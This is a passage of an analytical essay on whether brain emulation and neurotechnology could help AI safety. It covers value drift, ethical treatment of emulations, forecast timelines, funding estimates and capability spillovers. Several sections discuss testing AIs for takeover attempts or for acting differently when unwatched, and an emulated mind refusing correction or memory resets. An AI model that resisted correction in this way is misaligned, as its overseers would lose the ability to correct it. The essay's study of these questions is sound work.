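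A perfect copy that could learn would still change, as people do. At Berkeley, Avramidou raised the concern of value drift, in which an emulation's values gradually move away from those of the person it came from. She compared it to natural selection. Suppose an operator regularly copies the emulations that finish the most work and deletes the slowest. After enough rounds, the population will favor work over rest, family or raising objections, even if no individual has changed its mind. Avramidou replied that people can shape the environment, so they could reward cooperation with humans instead. That might work, but the outcome would then depend on the operator's incentives as well as the copied person's values.

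Operators could also edit the copies. Participants at Berkeley listed easy modification as an advantage of lo-fi emulations, and abuse as a risk. If a copied researcher kept refusing a task, the owner could adjust the software until the refusals stopped. The original person's good character would then be poor evidence of how the edited copy would behave. Attempts to make the copy smarter could also change its character, since much smaller changes to brain chemistry already affect personality. The owner could also switch an emulation off or run a thousand versions that were more obedient, whereas a human employee can quit or call a journalist.

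Another question is whom to copy. One commenter on the dialogue argued that anyone who volunteers for a scan that destroys their brain is "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic". Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers accept serious risks for sane reasons, and that people who are about to die anyway might volunteer. The 2026 essay raises the broader doubt that even a perfect copy of a good person may not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. It also suggests that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have tested the model far more thoroughly.

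Supporters can reply that human motives are at least familiar, and that researchers could check whether an emulation responds for the same internal reasons as a biological brain. This is a fair reason to prefer emulation to an AI with unknown goals. But no person has been paused, duplicated and run at five times normal speed, so a person's track record doesn't cover how their emulation would behave under those conditions. Developers would want to test copies under them before trusting the copies.

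### What people would owe an emulation

Those tests might be morally wrong. The philosopher Robert Long told the 2023 workshop that emulations are an easy case for moral concern because they are so similar to humans. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate the problem with a fictional emulation called Emma. Her makers build her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They stage fake escapes to see whether she will attack humanity, and erase her memory when she chooses badly. For office work, they reset her to a state in which she believes she has just come back from vacation, and then they sell copies of her.

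Bradley and Saad list ten possible wrongs in this story: creating Emma for such purposes, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her political rights. Many of these are ordinary safety measures. For example, testing how an AI behaves when it believes nobody is watching requires deceiving it, and correcting its goals requires altering its mind without its consent.

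Bradley and Saad also answer several defenses of how Emma is treated. Her makers might give her enough pleasure to outweigh the harm, but that wouldn't erase the wrong, and one copy's pleasant life can't compensate another copy that they deleted. The makers might argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. Or they might train Emma to agree to her treatment, but much of that training would happen before she could agree to anything. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay such systems until these problems are resolved, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

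Emma is a harder case than the trusted researcher in the uploading proposal. She begins as an incoherent average of many brains and goes through millions of years of subjective time before she can think clearly. A faithful copy of one volunteer would be coherent from the start, and the volunteer could agree beforehand to surveillance, staged tests and memory resets. That would answer part of the objection. However, the copy might change its mind after waking, and it would have as much right to do so as the volunteer had. If its operators respect that decision, they lose the power to correct or reset it. If they override it, they are holding a person captive, which becomes harder to deny as the copy becomes more accurate.

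## Whether neurotechnology can arrive in time, and whether speeding it up is safe

Even a trustworthy emulation would do little for AI safety if it arrived ten years after AGI. Funders who speed up neurotechnology to make AI safer are relying on differential technology development, and their argument has three premises:

1. Neurotechnology lowers the risk from AI.
2. Money can bring it forward by enough to matter.
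3. The same money doesn't bring dangerous AI forward by more.

The first premise is still mostly untested. The other two are about dates, and some simple arithmetic shows how they fit together. Suppose useful neurotechnology is due in year N and AGI in year A. If funding brings neurotechnology forward by n years and AGI forward by a years, then:

lead time = (A − N) + (n − a)

The funding lengthens the lead only if n is larger than a. The technology must also arrive before AGI, early enough for people to use it. If AGI is due in 2030 and emulation in 2048, speeding up emulation by five years still means it arrives 13 years after AGI. The LabWeek organizers gave shrinking AGI timelines as a reason to hurry, but shorter timelines also make it less likely that hurrying will be enough.

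### AI forecasts and neurotechnology forecasts

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this term they mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

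Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will soon be superhuman at some kinds of engineering without becoming dramatically different.

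Estimates for neurotechnology are much later. A 2022 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that, with a concerted effort, devices then in development might meaningfully help AI safety in 10 to 20 years. Without that effort, it estimated that technologies in clinical trials would take about 30 years, give or take 20, to have large-scale effects.

The history of implants supports the longer figures. In 1957, surgeons first implanted electrodes to restore hearing, but US regulators did not approve cochlear implants for adults until 1984. In 2004, a paralyzed man controlled an artificial hand through an array of electrodes in his brain, but by 2022 no company had won US approval to sell such a device.

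Schons optimistically guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Both dates depend on researchers first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. Schons adds that the human date could easily slip by another 20 to 50 years.

The table shows how these programs would compare with two of the AI forecasts if work began in January 2027.

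| Program | Finished | Against Patel's 2030 | Against Erdil's 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2037 | 7 years late | 3 years early |
| 15 years | 2042 | 12 years late | 2 years late |
| 20 years | 2047 | 17 years late | 7 years late |
| Human emulation | about 2048 | 18 years late | 8 years late |

Only the fastest program beats either date. Erdil's 2040 is a median, so even on his view there is a substantial chance that AI arrives before 2037. Finishing three years early would also give less than three years of better alignment work, because surgeons would first have to fit the devices and researchers would have to learn to use them.

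### Whether AI could shorten the program

AI may speed up neuroscience as well. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that it will drive much of the coming progress in mapping brain wiring, and it has already made proofreading those maps far cheaper. The overall gain depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up:

new length = old length × (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can speed up and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If half of a 10-year program is surgery, healing and watching patients for side effects, the program still takes five years even if AI makes the analysis in the other half instantaneous. For a program to finish by 2030, AI would have to eliminate 70% of the time if it would otherwise take 10 years, or 85% if it would take 20. If AI sped up its share of the work only tenfold, that share would have to be about 78% of the 10-year program or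 94% of the 20-year one.

Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps, because chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. AI's help would also probably come with little time left, since an AI that could compress decades of brain research into a few years would probably be close to AGI itself.

The most detailed attempt to answer this is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the skeptical memo cited earlier for its speed estimates. Its author, who posts as djbinder, asks how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and people spent about $10 billion on equipment. Working out how neurons change with experience would take 3 to 12 months, since each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take 2 to 4 months, and so would scanning a human. djbinder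 puts the total at roughly 6 months if everything works the first time, but thinks it could easily exceed 12. The longest estimates for the three steps add up to 20 months. A failed mouse test would mean repeating some of the work, and a cautious team might want to test the method on a monkey before scanning a human.

### Whether a pause would be long enough

Those months might be available if developers paused. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center estimates a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

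That pause has no fixed length. Its purpose is security, so it would end when the companies' defenses were good enough, whether or not any neurotechnology was ready. On Patel's forecast, a 10-year program that began in 2027 would need a pause of at least seven years. Even djbinder's most optimistic schedule for emulation after AGI takes about six months, so a three-month pause would cover only about half of it. A two-year pause would cover the 20-month case and leave four months to use the result.

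The timing of the pause also matters, because djbinder's schedule assumes that superintelligent AI designs the experiments and does the analysis. If developers paused before building such a system, emulation would take longer, though probably not as long as it would with today's tools. If they paused afterwards, they would already have built the system that emulation was supposed to make safer.

### What a hundred million dollars would buy

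djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. He puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and notes that most such forecasts are for simulating a few seconds of brain activity. On those dates, money spent now would mainly help by shortening the wait for emulation after AGI.

More funding wouldn't bring whole-brain emulation much sooner. djbinder estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months, or nine days. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, so the field couldn't use a large sum quickly. The slowest step, learning how neurons change, probably needs AI that doesn't exist yet, and that AI could redo much of the earlier work.

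Nine days would matter only if a global moratorium on AI development held for almost long enough to finish an emulation, then collapsed in the last nine days. If emulation takes 12 months, the chance of this is at most 0.9%, and djbinder uses 0.3%. He gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if they would, a 10% chance that world politics permits a moratorium. In the worlds where all this works out, he assumes that having emulations cuts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplied together:

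0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

That is a reduction of three in a million for $100 million. djbinder expresses it as 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The return per dollar falls as spending rises, from 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million investment, which he thinks might be worth making, to only 0.05 for a $1 billion one. This is somewhat encouraging for small grant programs like Foresight's and discouraging for a crash program.

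Every input is a guess, and the result is proportional to each of them. Someone who gave emulations a 50% chance of being useful and a moratorium a 30% chance of happening would get a result 15 times higher, or 4.5 basis points. If the money also saved three months instead of nine days, the result would be roughly ten times higher again. The estimate also excludes BCIs and anything researchers learn before they finish an emulation.

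His case against relying on emulations depends on cost as well as timing. Running one would cost around $40,000 an hour, so the hundred sped-up copies of a trusted researcher imagined in the uploading dialogue would cost about $35 billion a year, or $70 million for each year of work they did. A government might pay that in an emergency, but only for work that it wouldn't trust to an AI or couldn't get from living researchers.

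### Whether partial emulations would help AI developers first

djbinder also estimates how much the same $100 million would speed up AI. He assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that the money would amount to 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The product is 0.21% of a year, or less than a day, with a high estimate of four days. On these figures, the funding brings emulation forward by more than it brings AI forward. Its weakness is that nine days is too little to matter.

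The Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls emulation research net harmful takes a very different view of spillovers. Its author thinks a finished human emulation would be extremely valuable, because it could make itself smarter and help prevent an AI catastrophe, but sees danger in the years before anyone finishes one.

Researchers will learn to copy some parts of the brain before others, because some are easier to reach, measure and understand. Along the way they will build partial emulations, which reproduce some of what makes brains capable but not a whole person. Suppose a team emulates a mouse brain as practice for a human one. An AI company could copy the simulated cortex, make it many times larger and train it for its own purposes. The result might learn as efficiently as a brain without any of the human values that made emulation attractive. The author expects research that solves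 between 5% and 95% of the problem to do harm, and thinks most projects would stall in that range.

Machine learning could make this worse. A team that can't measure how neurons change over several days might train a neural network to learn rules for those changes. The rules could work without being the ones a human brain uses. The copy might then behave like the original person for 30 seconds but gradually become less human as the artificial rules took effect. By then the team would also have shown AI companies how to turn brain data into more capable software.

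The author doubts that a project this large could keep its methods secret for years, though secrecy is an obvious defense. A safer option is to copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out learning, which is probably the part AI companies would most want. But the author thinks a mind that lasts only a minute would be about as useful as a language model.

djbinder's estimate relies heavily on history, and the author agrees that neuroscience has given AI researchers little so far. The author's explanation is that neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to have much worth taking. At least one company is already looking. According to the essay, Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". djbinder does allow for a sudden breakthrough in the high estimate, at a 20% chance per decade. The disagreement is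 largely over whether a serious emulation project would make that chance much higher.

One commenter objected that AI companies are improving their models quickly without help from brains. The author replied that the case for emulation assumes a human brain can do something important that AI can't, so copying part of that ability would also be valuable to AI companies. This is a strong reply to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to people who want them for their values, since an emulation could be no smarter than existing AI and still be easier to trust.

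Short AI timelines weaken both the case for emulation research and the case against it. If AI matches the best experts by 2030, a mouse emulation in 2035 would come too late to speed that up, and a human emulation in 2048 would come too late to make it safer. If full automation comes in 2040 or later, emulation research has more time to help and to do damage. The essay's author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and expects almost nobody to agree.

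### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain's drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts that a project to build a true human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities first, but he still thinks some kinds of brain mapping are worth funding. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he distinguishes the cortex and several other regions, which run large learning algorithms, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain the circuits behind innate drives. These drives include hunger and, he believes, the social instincts that help make people kind.

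A developer who understood the learning algorithms first could build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the drives first, preferably long before they understand the algorithms. Most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms are working on the learning algorithms first.

Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, could help reverse that order by speeding up research on the drives more than research on learning. A map of an adult cortex mostly shows what the animal has learned, much as a trained model's parameters do. It gives only indirect evidence of how the learning happened, and scientists have already published thousands of papers on the cortex. The drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a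 year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, so a map that showed which ones to study first could save a lot of time.

The essay's author gives this argument a little credit but has two main doubts. First, a whole-brain map would include the cortex, so publishing it could make a partial emulation easier to build. Second, research that is safe because it avoids the core of intelligence may be unable to explain what drives a very intelligent mind. Byrnes answers that every option is likely to fail, so people should choose the least bad one. He would accept a small risk of speeding up AI in exchange for substantial progress on alignment. The essay's author wouldn't trust most researchers or funders to judge that trade-off, because earlier safety research often made AI more capable.

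Timing is also a problem for Byrnes. In 2023 he wrote that it was "not crazy to hope" for a map of a whole human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer in a Princeton connectomics lab replied that even a mouse map within a decade was somewhat optimistic. Byrnes has since mentioned 2040, or 2050 and later if funding is poor. A map of only the hypothalamus and brainstem would be much smaller and could presumably come sooner.

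### Neural democratisation

Even without bringing AGI closer, brain research could also make AI more dangerous by increasing the number of groups able to build it. Michael Bain and Allan McCay called this possibility the "neural democratisation of AI" in 2024. According to *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (McCay, 2026), better neurotechnology would produce more brain data and so better models of the brain. AI researchers could use those models to build systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then afford to develop frontier AI, so regulators would have more developers to monitor.

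If an idea from neuroscience cut the cost of training a leading model from $1 billion to $10 million, the first company to reach AGI might get there only slightly sooner, but many more companies could follow. A moratorium would also become harder to enforce. That is a particular problem for emulation, because djbinder estimates that it has value only if a moratorium holds, which would give emulations time to arrive.

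So far this is a hypothesis. Bain, McCay and their colleague Avinash Singh leave open whether neurotechnology will fundamentally advance AI, and acknowledge that brain-inspired systems might be safer. They cite an experiment in which a person's brain-wave recordings improved a language model's performance by changing which words it gave weight to. The recordings were an extra input, so the experiment doesn't show that brain data makes a model cheaper to train.

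### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

A fruit fly's brain has well under the million neurons that Schons set as a condition for his dates. If an emulated fly learned to avoid an odor and still avoided it the next day, human emulation in the late 2040s would look more realistic. If researchers still can't emulate a fly that does this by the early 2030s, even the late 2040s is probably too early.

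djbinder's claim that AI will make most earlier work obsolete is cheaper to check. Researchers could take brain images from ten years ago and see whether current software can extract good wiring diagrams from them. If it can, data collected now may keep its value after AGI. If the old images lack information that emulation turns out to need, djbinder's nine days may be generous.

Researchers could test for spillovers by giving two teams the same computing budget to design AI models, but giving only one team detailed maps of the cortex. If that team's models needed much less data to learn, the net-harm argument and neural democratisation would both become more plausible. But running the experiment would create the dangerous capability it was meant to detect. It may be safer to watch companies such as Flourish. If they spend hundreds of millions of dollars over several years and their models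 learn no more efficiently than anyone else's, the danger is probably smaller than the essay suggests.

Byrnes's proposal could start with one social drive in mice. Researchers would use a wiring map to predict which neurons produce the drive, then switch those neurons off to see whether the behavior disappears. Next they would build a similar drive into a simple artificial agent and check whether the agent treats others well in new situations. If it did, and AI developers had gained no new insight into learning from the map, Byrnes would have an example of brain research that helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.
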